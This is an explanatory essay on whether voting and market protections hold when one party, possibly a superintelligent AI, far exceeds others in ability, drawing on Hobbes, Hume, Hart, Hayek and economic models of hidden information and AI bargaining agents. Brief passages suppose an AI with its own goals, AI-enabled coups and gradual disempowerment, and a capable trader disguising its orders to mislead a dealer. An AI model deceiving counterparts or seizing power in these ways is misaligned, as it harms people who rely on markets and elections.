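# Democracy and Markets When One Party Is Far More Capable Than the Others

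## What voting and markets protect people from, and what they assume about ability

Voting and markets are the two main ways large numbers of strangers make decisions together without having to trust one another. In a market economy, people decide what to make and who gets it by buying and selling at prices they agree on. In a representative democracy, adult citizens choose the people who govern them and can vote them out at a later election. Most rich countries combine the two. Trade allocates most goods and services, while elected governments write the rules of trade and intervene where it goes wrong.

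Neither voting nor markets require people to be good. A selfish baker still has to bake bread that somebody wants, and a vain minister still has to face the voters. A safety property is a protection like these, which holds even when participants are selfish or mistaken. A failure mode is a known way in which the institution goes wrong despite such protections.

Most of these protections developed among humans, whose abilities differ only within limits. The capability gap between two parties is the difference in how well they can learn, reason, plan, persuade and act. Rough parity means that no party is so much more capable than the others that they cannot check, match or resist it. A party that breaks rough parity might be a company, a government, a small group with advanced AI, or an AI system with goals of its own. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds any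 human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Five protections and how they fail

The simplest protection is the power to refuse a deal. Each side of a bargain has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the bargaining fails. As long as the other side cannot make that worse, a voluntary trade leaves neither side worse off, by its own estimate, than not trading. But that estimate can be wrong when one side cannot judge what is being traded. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one will offer only an average price, so owners of sound cars don't sell, and the cars left on sale get worse. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is the standard case of harm from hidden information. The power to refuse also doesn't protect people outside the deal. A factory and its customers may both be content while its smoke harms the neighbours, which is an external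 cost.

Markets protect people by giving them alternatives. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic statement in 1962, in a passage that National Review reprinted. He argued that customers are protected from any one seller because they can buy from others, sellers because they can find other customers, and workers because they can work for other employers. The market does this, he wrote, "impersonally and without centralized authority". The protection fails under monopoly, because a seller without rivals can charge more and produce less than people would have bought at a competitive price.

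Markets and elections protect against individual error by combining many people's judgments. A price reflects the choices of many buyers and sellers, most of whom know only their own part of the economy. In an election, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and their mistakes are independent, a large majority will be right more often than any one of them. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so few voters have much reason to study the issues, and many stay ignorant. Demagogues also weaken this protection by leading many people into the same mistake, so that their errors no longer cancel out.

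Voting also lets people remove bad rulers. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in Der Spiegel (1987) that there are only two forms of state, those in which people can get rid of their government without bloodshed and those in which they cannot. He did not much care which one was called "democracy". Capture can erode this protection, because a special interest keeps getting the policies it wants even after voters change the government.

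Last, the rules bind everyone, including the powerful. Contracts, property and election results are worth little if the richest or best-armed party can ignore them. The familiar failure in democracies is majority tyranny, in which everyone obeys the law but the majority has written it to disadvantage everyone else.

### Four kinds of parity

People often say that a fair deal or a fair election needs "equal" parties, and they can mean quite different things by it.

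Parity in information means that both sides know the relevant facts. Most consumer law aims at it through labels, inspections and duties to disclose. But two sides can know the same facts without having parity in strategic reasoning. In chess, both players see the whole board, yet the stronger one wins almost every time because she sees further ahead, and more disclosure would not help her opponent.

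Parity in persuasion and comprehension means that each side can follow the other's reasons and keep its own judgement while listening. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a paper on what theories of government assume about ability, uses a court case to distinguish a lack of comprehension from a lack of information, which are easy to confuse. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its developer kept the workings secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so people could have followed it if the developer had published it. Rost worries about a system whose reasoning people could not follow even if they were shown every step.

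Finally, parity in force and mutual need is about leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to harm it. A striking worker has leverage over an employer even if the employer knows more, argues better and plans further ahead. A person can also be fully informed, think quickly and hold firm opinions but have no leverage.

The five protections don't all depend equally on these assumptions about ability. The rough pairing below shows why a gap in one kind of ability can disable one protection but leave another intact.

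| Protection | What has to hold | Parity it leans on most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a bad trade | The weaker party can recognise a bad offer and can live without the deal | Information; force and mutual need |
| Rivals limit any seller | Some other seller can keep pace with the leader | Strategic reasoning, between the sellers |
| Many judgements outweigh one error | People form views that no single party has manufactured | Persuasion and comprehension |
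| Removing rulers without violence | Voters notice bad results, and the ruler cannot override the count | Comprehension; force and mutual need |
| Rules bind everyone | The others can combine to punish the strongest offender | Force and mutual need |

### Hobbes, Hume and Hart on equality

The oldest arguments on this subject are mostly about force. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Hobbes based his account of government on the claim that people are roughly equal. He granted that some are stronger, but argued that the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". In *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, he defined equals as people who "can do equal things one against the other", and reasoned that people are equal because anyone can do the greatest of these things, which is to kill.

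Hobbes then argues that people of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so they become rivals for the same goods. Nobody, "how strong or wise soever he be", can count on living out a natural life by his own strength. Even the strongest person therefore benefits from giving up the liberty to do as he likes, provided others do the same, and from accepting a common power that enforces the agreement. If the strongest person were not vulnerable, he would no longer have this reason to give up his liberty or accept a common power.

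Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence is only experience, and equal time gives everyone an equal share of it. But he excluded from the comparison the arts that rest on words, and science, which he said very few people have. Those are close to persuasion and strategic reasoning, so his equality of mind leaves out the faculties in which a capability gap would probably matter most. His two routes for the weak also have conditions, since a plot has to stay secret and an alliance has to hold. A party that could read its opponents' messages and reliably set them against one another would block both.

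A century after Hobbes ruled out this case, David Hume took it up in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that rules of property and fairness exist because they are useful, and that they lapse wherever they stop being useful. People would not bother to divide things up in limitless abundance, and they would not respect the divisions in a famine or a shipwreck. He then imagined a species living among human beings, rational but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist, or make us feel its resentment, however badly we provoked it. Hume thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat such creatures gently, but we would not be bound by justice towards them, and they could hold no property against us: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume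 on Resentment*, stresses that these creatures can still obey, hand things over and resent their position. But they have no part in making the conventions and get no benefit from them.

This account is harder to dismiss if it describes what the strong have a selfish reason to do, rather than what they owe the weak. Many readers will reject it as a moral claim, but the selfish reason matters for safety because safety properties are supposed to hold even when people are selfish.

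Hume's own examples suggest that having less force does not always leave a group without rights. He said that animals are plainly in the position of the imaginary species. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of America "tempted us to imagine" the same about them, and that Europeans threw off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He also wrote that men, when united, have the bodily force to keep women in slavery, and that in many nations they did. Yet he thought women could commonly break up this male "confederacy" through address and charm, and win a share of the rights. In his account, women's skill in persuasion and men's difficulty in staying united make up for women's lesser force.

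The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its modern form in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He listed a few obvious facts about human beings that explain why every workable legal system restricts violence, protects some form of property and enforces promises. One is "approximate equality". People differ in strength and even more in intellect, but no individual can dominate the others for long without help, since "even the strongest must sleep at times". Everyone therefore benefits from mutual restraint.

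Hart also used the same fact to explain enforcement. Punishment works when the people who support the rules are stronger than the people who break them. If a few people were vastly stronger than everyone else, the lawbreakers might be the stronger side, and trying to punish them could be as dangerous as their crimes. The weak would have to submit to a strong man, on the best terms they could get, in return for his protection. Hart's example was international relations. States have differed enormously in strength, and for centuries organised sanctions among them were impossible and international law was limited to matters that no state considered vital.

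He also saw that approximate equality between individuals does not guarantee that all of them are protected. Slave-owning societies had law, and the masters could treat one another scrupulously. A dominant group needs enough voluntary cooperation among its own members to coerce the rest, and it can keep doing so for a very long time if the rest cannot organise.

### Bounded and radical gaps

One objection is that markets and elections have always operated among very unequal people, and would have failed long ago if they needed equality. Patients cannot check a surgeon's reasoning, shoppers know less about milk than the supermarket does, and hardly any voter could run a central bank.

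Voting and markets did fail the colonised and the enslaved, the people Hume and Hart had in mind. But they can work when one side knows far more, as with surgeons and supermarkets, because the weaker side needs to understand little. Rost gives the example of central banks. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers in public, and replace them. Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about elections in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, without knowing the best policy in advance.

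The important distinction is therefore between bounded gaps in ability, where the weaker side can still judge the stronger side's performance for itself, and radical gaps, where it cannot. The weaker side can rely on advisers, as with the staff economists, and still count as judging for itself, provided it has some independent reason to trust them. The distinction comes from Rost, who treats it as a matter of degree with no sharp threshold.

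If a "radical" gap means that people can no longer judge the stronger party, then oversight fails under a radical gap almost by definition. The open questions are whether such gaps will arise, in which fields, and whether tools or advisers can close them. The definition also leaves out force. Hume's imaginary creatures would lose everything to their masters even though they could judge their masters' conduct, so their gap might count as bounded.

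A radical gap in ability across government as a whole is still a forecast in late 2026. Rost treats superintelligent authority as a future possibility and notes that leaders of major AI laboratories expect superintelligence within years. Researchers as a group have expected slower progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median date for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of cognitive tasks was 2047. That survey is three years old, and the estimates had been moving earlier.

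### Three answers

One view is that a wider gap in ability would make the existing failures of voting and markets worse but change nothing else. Monopolies would last longer, hidden information would do more damage, and demagogues would become more skilled. Known remedies, such as competition law and disclosure, would still help, though governments might need far more of them.

A second answer is that new failures appear that those remedies were never meant to address. Rost's work fits this answer, since he finds structural failures on four of his six tests for a superintelligent authority. So do the views of writers who fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because nobody needs their work any longer, or a coup carried out with AI in place of soldiers and officials.

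The third answer is that the protections largely hold, and its fullest defence is Goldstein and Salib's paper of August 2026. To test "liberalism", by which they mean democratically governed market economies, they take the standard arguments for markets and for democracy one at a time and ask whether each survives advanced AI, the settlement of space and a transformed economy. They conclude that most do and that several become stronger. Their preferred precedent is Marx, who identified real pressures in early industrial capitalism and projected them forward to a crisis. They think he went wrong because he left out how markets and elected governments would respond, and that many current forecasts about AI repeat the mistake.

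They do not claim that existing institutions can stay as they are. If anyone could make AI voters cheaply, for instance, whoever bought the most computing power could buy elections, and they think the remedies would probably have to be constitutional. They also concede that the case for pooling voters' knowledge may weaken as technology makes individual predictions more accurate.

They say little about the capability gap itself, so the third answer is less secure in the most radical cases than their general conclusion suggests. They argue that civilisations of very different technical levels can still gain from trade, because each does better by specialising in what it gives up least to produce. They concede that the intelligence gap between humans and AIs could grow so wide that the cost of communicating with people would stop anyone from hiring them, but they reply that this cost would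 give humans or AIs an economic reason to enhance human abilities.

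## Market prices when one trader knows far more than the rest

Of the protections in the previous section, market prices seem to depend least on ability, because people can use a price well while knowing almost nothing about what determines it. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic example in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a tin mine closes, or a manufacturer finds a new use for tin. The few people who learn of it buy more tin or sell less, and the price rises. Canners everywhere then use less tin, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Almost none of them know which event raised the price of tin, and knowing wouldn't change what they should do.

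In arguing against central planning, Hayek granted that a committee of experts might have most of a society's scientific knowledge. But a great deal of useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty, and it is scattered among many people. Planners can't get it from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Prices let each person act on what she knows while adjusting to what everyone else knows.

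A far more capable trader does little harm in this story. If an AI system works out from satellite pictures that a mine has flooded and buys tin before anyone else, the people who sold to it lose some money, and every canner learns sooner to economise. The canner needs to know what a tonne of tin is worth to her own business, and she probably knows that better than anyone. She doesn't have to follow the system's reasoning, and since everyone pays roughly the same price, she doesn't have to out-bargain anyone either.

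### What the first welfare theorem promises

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is a formal version of the claim that prices coordinate people well. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford at the current prices, and supply equals demand for every good. Under the theorem, this outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

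The theorem needs strong assumptions. No buyer or seller can be large enough to move prices. Everything people care about must have a price, which rules out external costs. In the standard version, both sides also know what they are trading, and people always want a little more of something.

The proof is short for an economy in which people only trade goods that already exist. Suppose another way of dividing the same goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and spent the money left over on something extra. So the new bundles together cost more than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

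This proof requires people to choose well for themselves, but they don't have to be equally clever. The result has nothing to do with fairness. If one person owns all the food and a thousand others own nothing he wants, leaving them hungry is efficient as long as he would rather keep the food. A second theorem adds that, under further assumptions, a society could reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. Which outcome it reaches depends largely on the redistribution. Goldstein and Salib accept this, and rely on taxes and transfers to move money from people who would benefit little from an extra dollar to people who would benefit a lot.

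An efficient market doesn't protect people from a fall in the price of what they sell. If a machine does a translator's work for a hundredth of her fee, she can lose most of her income without any market failure.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that market failure is the crucial question for markets in the far future. They examine concentration, external costs, the cost of making deals, and neglect of the distant future. They do not examine hidden information, the market failure that follows most directly from a wide capability gap.

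### A dealer whose customers know more than he does

Somebody who buys a share is paying for what the company will turn out to be worth, and the seller may know more about that. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models how this affects prices. A dealer offers to buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Customers arrive one at a time, and he can't tell which of them are informed. He has no costs, and competition holds his expected profit at zero, so the gap between his two prices comes entirely from the risk of trading with someone who knows more. Dealers who learned to collude would widen the gap further. The informed customers may be company insiders, but Glosten and Milgrom note that they may also be people who are unusually good at analysing public information, so the model also applies when some traders simply reason better than others.

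In a simple numerical example, an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chance. A share μ of orders comes from traders who know the value and buy if it is 100 or sell if it is 0. The other orders come from ordinary traders, who are equally likely to buy or sell whatever the value is.

An order to buy makes it more likely that the asset is worth 100. Purchases make up a fraction μ + (1−μ)/2 of all orders if the asset is worth 100, and (1−μ)/2 if it is worth 0. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the asset is worth 100, given a purchase, is (1+μ)/2, so the dealer breaks even by selling at 50(1+μ). By the same reasoning, he buys at 50(1−μ). An ordinary trader on either side loses 50μ on average compared with trading at 50, and these losses cover what the dealer loses to informed traders.

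Ordinary traders accept this because they have other reasons to trade. One needs cash for a house, and another has savings to invest. Suppose their gains from trading are evenly distributed between 0 and 40. Those who would gain less than 50μ don't trade. As they leave, informed traders make up more of the remaining orders, so the dealer moves his prices further apart and more ordinary traders leave.

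Suppose 50 of 200 potential traders, or 25%, are informed. The process stops when 75 of the 150 ordinary traders have left. Informed traders now place 50 of the 125 orders, so μ is 0.4, and the dealer buys at 30 and sells at 70. Each informed trader gains 30 and each remaining ordinary trader loses 20, so total gains equal total losses. The 75 who left have given up gains averaging 10 each, which nobody else receives.

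| Informed share of potential traders | Informed share of actual orders (μ) | Dealer buys at / sells at | Ordinary traders who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 44 / 56 | 14% |
| 20% | 28% | 36 / 64 | 35% |
| 25% | 40% | 30 / 70 | 50% |
| 27% | 48% | 26 / 74 | 60% |
| 30% | no trade | no trade | 100% |

The market closes when informed traders make up more than about 28% of potential traders. If p is their share, then μ has to equal p / [p + (1−p)(1−1.25μ)], and once p passes 0.276 no value of μ satisfies this while any ordinary traders remain. The share of ordinary traders still trading drops abruptly from nearly a third just below the threshold to zero just above it, because each round of departures costs the dealer more than he can recover from the people who stay.

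Glosten and Milgrom found that a market which closes in this way tends to stay closed, because the dealer learns what informed customers know by watching them trade and stops learning when trading stops. The market can reopen once the informed customers leave or their information comes out some other way, such as in a company's published accounts. They also showed that the market never closes if ordinary traders' demand doesn't respond to price, since the dealer can then always charge them enough to cover his losses to informed customers.

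One suggested remedy, contrary to the usual case for competition, is to give the dealer some monopoly power and legally limit the gap between his buying and selling prices. He could then accept losses on some trades and make them up on others. Everyone could gain from this, because trading would continue and prices would become more accurate. If the dealer had close rivals, they would undercut him as soon as he tried to recover his losses.

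The informed traders in the example already know the answer, so greater intelligence would not make them more dangerous in this one asset. Only their share of the trading changes from row to row. Better knowledge matters up to that point. If they were right only three times in four, the dealer's prices would be half as far from 50 for the same μ. But a trader who knew everything and placed one in every thousand orders would cost each ordinary trader only 0.05 on an asset with an average value of 50.

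Such a trader might not stay small. It might know what thousands of assets are worth at once, and its profits would pay for more trading. But a large trader has some reason to hold back, because each purchase pushes the price closer to the value it knows and reduces the profit on the next one. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled a market with a single insider, who faces this problem.

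A dealer can survive among customers he could never outthink if he knows roughly how many of them there are, and Glosten and Milgrom assume that he does. If a capable trader could disguise its share of the orders by imitating savers and house buyers, the dealer would set his buying and selling prices too close together and lose money without understanding why. In this setting, the difference between a bounded and a radical gap seems to depend largely on whether the dealer knows how badly he is outmatched, even if he doesn't understand the asset.

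### Why somebody has to be paid to know

Keeping informed traders out altogether would make prices less accurate. In the example with μ at 0.4, one purchase raises the dealer's estimate of the asset's value from 50 to 70, and a second would raise it to about 84 if the mix of customers stayed the same. Glosten and Milgrom prove that, if buying and selling stay reasonably balanced, the dealer's estimate and the traders' estimates converge as trades accumulate. Others who never deal with informed traders, such as a firm deciding whether to build a factory, can then use the more accurate price.

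*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows why a fully accurate price can't last when information is costly. The traders in its model all start out alike, and each can either pay a cost c to learn something about an asset's return or infer what she can from the price. If the price revealed everything the informed traders knew, they would have no advantage over those who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But then the price would contain no information, and paying would be worthwhile again. In the model, random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, which hides just enough of what informed traders know for them to earn back what they spent.

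They solved the model for one special case, with normally distributed returns and traders whose dislike of risk doesn't change with their wealth. When some traders pay and others don't, the market settles where

Var(return given the price) / Var(return given the information) = e^(2ac).

The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price with that of someone who paid for information, and a measures dislike of risk. If ac is 0.1, the person who sees only the price faces about 22% more variance. As c falls towards zero, the ratio falls to one, and people who see only the price know almost as much as those who paid.

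In this model, cheap AI analysis would benefit ordinary investors as long as anyone could buy it. Informed traders earn no more than their costs because others can pay the same c and join them. If one firm owned the only system able to find the information, nobody could join it, and nothing in the model would push its profits down to its costs. Investors would then benefit less from a bigger gap between the best and second-best analyst than from cheaper analysis for everyone.

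### What speed races cost investors

Researchers have measured in detail the cost of one kind of capability gap, the gap in speed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied races to react to public news. When the price of a futures contract on American shares jumps in Chicago, trading firms around the world see at almost the same moment that related prices elsewhere are out of date. The fastest firm has no information that its rivals lack, but it trades at an old price before whoever offered it can cancel.

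Standard exchange records leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who won a race but not who else was racing. The three researchers obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts, between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had about one race a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by between five and ten millionths of a second. Six firms won 82% of the races, which accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

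An average race was worth only about £2, but together the races cost around £53 for every million pounds traded outside them. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolating to share markets worldwide, they put the sum at stake at about $5 billion a year, with estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under different definitions of a race. They don't think households saving for retirement need to worry about this. They also note that the move from human to electronic trading reduced trading costs overall, so investors may be better off with fast firms than they were without them.

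The loss arises because exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, which makes tiny differences in speed valuable. The proposed remedy is to collect orders over a short interval and process them together in an auction. Being a few microseconds earlier would then rarely matter, and nobody would have to slow down the fast firms or speed up the slow ones. But this would do much less against a trader with better judgement, whose orders would still be right when the auction took place. The London data are more than ten years old and measure only speed, so they are weak evidence of how much traders with a large advantage in reasoning would cost others.

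### Could a planner do without prices?

A sufficiently capable mind might make markets unnecessary if it could work out directly who should get scarce materials such as tin. Economists debated a version of this idea between the 1920s and the 1940s. Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no real prices for them, and so no way to use them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. Hayek objected that no board could gather the knowledge it needed.

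Hayek thought that even a planner who knew everything would need something like prices. She would have to give each scarce resource a number for how much it matters to the rest of the plan, or else rework the whole plan after every small change. So the dispute is about whether a planner could find the right numbers without people buying and selling.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens two obstacles to central control. It turns local know-how into data that can be sent elsewhere, and it lets a central office process far more of that data. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. A headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them.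 Local ownership produces more as long as managers can't pass their local knowledge on to headquarters.

Once the knowledge can travel, the answer depends on how much coordination is worth and how much headquarters can handle. Suppose there are N similar cafés and headquarters can process information about K of them. Central ownership then does better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)),

where λ is how many times more productive extra effort becomes under joint direction, and α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that a manager could realise alone. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 2.4 if headquarters can process half of them, but only 1.2 if it can process them all.

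As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite firms that used computers to take decisions away from local managers. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop mixed dough, which varieties it baked and when it handed out samples. Across American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But these firms plan internally while buying and selling at market prices, so their growth is weak evidence that a planner could replace the market around them. The trend also has other possible causes, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that it may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

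In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that a model of the firm can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He also argues that AI can move know-how from the centre to local businesses. A café chain's headquarters knows about marketing and supply, for example, but an independent owner with good AI could acquire those skills and do without the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this but expect the need for coordination to favour the centre where decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb's argument depends on AI spreading widely, while theirs is strongest if only a few organisations have the best systems.

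Goldstein and Salib raise a different objection, which is that aggregating knowledge differs from eliciting it. A computer can aggregate facts that somebody has already recorded, but people often can't state what they know or want, and reveal it only when they choose among real products at real prices. On a stronger reading of Hayek, which they also describe, some of this information doesn't exist until people choose. A woman may have no fixed view of how much longer a commute she would accept for a bigger flat until she has to pay for one. Goldstein and Salib add that even a perfectly informed planner couldn't improve on a market without failures, at least in dividing up existing resources, since by the first welfare theorem any gain for one person would make someone else worse off.

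This objection is stronger for knowledge of what people want than for knowledge of how to make things. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use Walmart's sales data as an example of central knowledge overtaking the local shopkeeper's, but those data record what customers chose at particular prices. A planner who abolished prices would no longer get such data. She could ask people what they wanted, but they would have good reason to exaggerate if they didn't have to give anything up. She could give people points to spend, but then she would be running a market. The advantage of markets looks less secure in production. If AI systems ran the factories and ships, they would already have much of the knowledge that Hayek attributed to people on the spot, and could pass it on directly. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, grants that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning,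 for example by improving prediction and logistics, but maintains that Hayek's argument still holds.

A planner or dominant firm that wants to serve ordinary people has to keep offering them choices to learn what they want, and this gives them some protection. But purchases reveal only the wants that people can pay to satisfy, so the sales data would not include the needs of the thousand hungry people with nothing to sell.

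## Bargains and contracts between unequal parties

In a large market, a company that buys tin pays about the same price as other buyers, even if it negotiates badly. But when two parties negotiate directly over a salary, a house or a supply contract, each relies mainly on its ability to refuse.

Suppose the owner of an old bicycle would sell it for anything over $30, and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain $50. A skilled haggler may take nearly all of that, but can't leave the other side worse off than with no deal. So someone who haggles badly risks only her share of the gain, as long as she always recognises a losing deal. If she can't, she can also lose what she already has.

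### Used cars and hidden faults

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that adverse selection can stop trade altogether, even when every trade would benefit both sides. In his model, used cars vary evenly in quality, and only the owner knows how good her car is. Suppose the cars are worth anywhere from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so all of them should be sold.

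At a price of $2,000, every owner would sell. The average car would then be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so buyers refuse. At $1,500, owners of the best quarter keep their cars. The average car still on offer is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer, so buyers refuse again. At any price p, the cars on offer are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 3p/4 to buyers, so no cars sell. Owners and buyers miss out on gains averaging $500 a car.

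Nobody gets cheated in Akerlof's model, because buyers know how little they know and can refuse to buy, but their refusal ends all trade. Akerlof therefore counted the loss of honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty. He thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave first. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65.

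Large enough gains from trade can keep the market open. If buyers valued each car at more than twice what it was worth to its owner, the average car on offer would be worth more to them than its price, and every car could sell. Sellers can also prove quality with repair records or a warranty, which costs little to offer on a sound car but a lot on a bad one. The law can require an inspection. In Akerlof's model, trade returns once both sides know each car's quality, to the extent that buyers can afford the cars.

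### Bad loans that disclosure does not reveal

Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) argue in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that a buyer can have every document for a financial product and still be unable to find a fault in it. Their simplest example relies on factoring. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding the two factors from the product takes longer. Computer scientists believe that no ordinary computer could do this for a product with a thousand digits. A seller could print such a number in a contract that pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded, matches the last digit of one of its factors. The seller knows the factors because she multiplied them, but the buyer can't find them and so can't tell what the contract is worth.

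Nobody sells contracts like that, but Arora and colleagues found the same difficulty in bundles of mortgages, which are supposed to protect buyers from hidden information. Suppose a bank bundles 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. It sells the right to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. Buyers don't know whether 10% or 15% of borrowers will default. If borrowers default independently, the higher rate lowers the expected value of the whole bundle by $5 million, but the value of the buyers' share by only about $150,000. The bank's share absorbs nearly all of the loss, so buyers have little need for the bank's private information about defaults.

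This works for one bundle, but a large bank sells thousands and can choose which loans go into each. In Arora and colleagues' model, loans fall into classes, such as loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. The bank knows which classes are bad, while buyers know only roughly how many bad classes to expect. Everyone can see which loans are in each bundle, and a bundle pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default.

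In the model even good loans default half the time, so a product made of 10,000 good loans would have about 5,000 defaults, give or take 50 or so. Suppose the product pays unless more than 5,200 of its loans default, and that one loan in a hundred is bad and certain to default. If the bank assigns loans at random, the product will contain about 100 bad ones and will fail roughly once in a thousand times. If the bank puts in 500 bad loans, the product will fail about 85% of the time, although 95% of its loans are still good.

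The buyer doesn't know which classes are bad, so she can't count them. She has to look for a group of products that draw on the same classes more often than chance would explain. With 1,000 classes, of which 20 are bad, there are more than 10^41 possible groups of 20. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check them all, so a bank would not try to fool her. For buyers with limited computing power, Arora and colleagues rely on a conjecture that no fast method can distinguish a well-hidden trap from a random assignment. How large a trap can stay hidden depends on the numbers of products, classes and loans.

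Disclosure rules help the buyer of a used car because they give her a fact she can use. The buyer of the loans can already see what each product contains from the public record, but she also needs the result of a calculation that nobody can carry out. Regulators have the same problem. A rule that made the bank say which classes it believed to be bad would help, but the bank might not have written that belief down and could deny having it.

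Ordinary disclosure might have been enough to protect two European banks in a case from the financial crisis. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with an investor who was betting against mortgages, and that together they had picked especially bad ones for a product called Abacus. The banks didn't know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages, and they lost almost $1 billion.

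A warranty against tampering wouldn't work either. In some versions of the model, the buyer can't prove that the bank rigged the products even after losing money, so a court couldn't enforce the promise. The bank could guarantee the payments themselves, but then it would keep the risk it wanted to sell. Other precautions look more promising. Somebody other than the bank could assign the loans by lot. Arora and colleagues also show that tamper-proof products are possible in their simple setting.

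The damage also depends on the form of the contract. If a product pays either everything or nothing, a hidden trap can cost buyers more than the bad loans themselves would. More common products pay gradually less as defaults rise. With these, the cost can't exceed that of the bad loans, but a trap could still raise it from roughly 1% of that amount to 10%. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Arora and colleagues expect that evidence of such tampering would be hard to find in market records.

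If the conjecture is right, a seller of ordinary ability could set this trap for a superintelligent buyer, because the seller's advantage comes from writing the contract. A cleverer adviser would help only with faults that are laborious to find, not with those that are infeasible to find. A buyer usually discovers within weeks that a car is bad, but a buyer of the rigged loans may never be able to judge how the seller treated her. The gap on this point is therefore radical, whichever party is more intelligent.

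### What a weaker agent costs its owner

Researchers have begun to measure how much a gap in skill matters in bargaining by having AI agents haggle with one another. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of real products, including electronics, cars and houses, with nine language models as buyers and sellers. Their baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models. When one of three weaker models replaced the seller, it took in 9.5% less on average, and when one replaced the buyer, it paid up to 2.1% more. These averages come from only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. Houses raised the average price to about $1.4 million, so a 2.1% difference came to about $30,000.

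For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models interview 69 employees in December 2025 about which of their belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. Each had a budget of $100. Claude agents then advertised the goods and haggled over them on the company's messaging system, without checking back with the employees.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees exchanged goods for only one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so all of the Haiku deals were hypothetical.

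For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was only $12. Anthropic notes that these estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. If the owner would have accepted $30, she gained $8 with the Haiku agent instead of $35 with the Opus agent, but was still better off than if she had kept the bike.

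Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices these employees had set.

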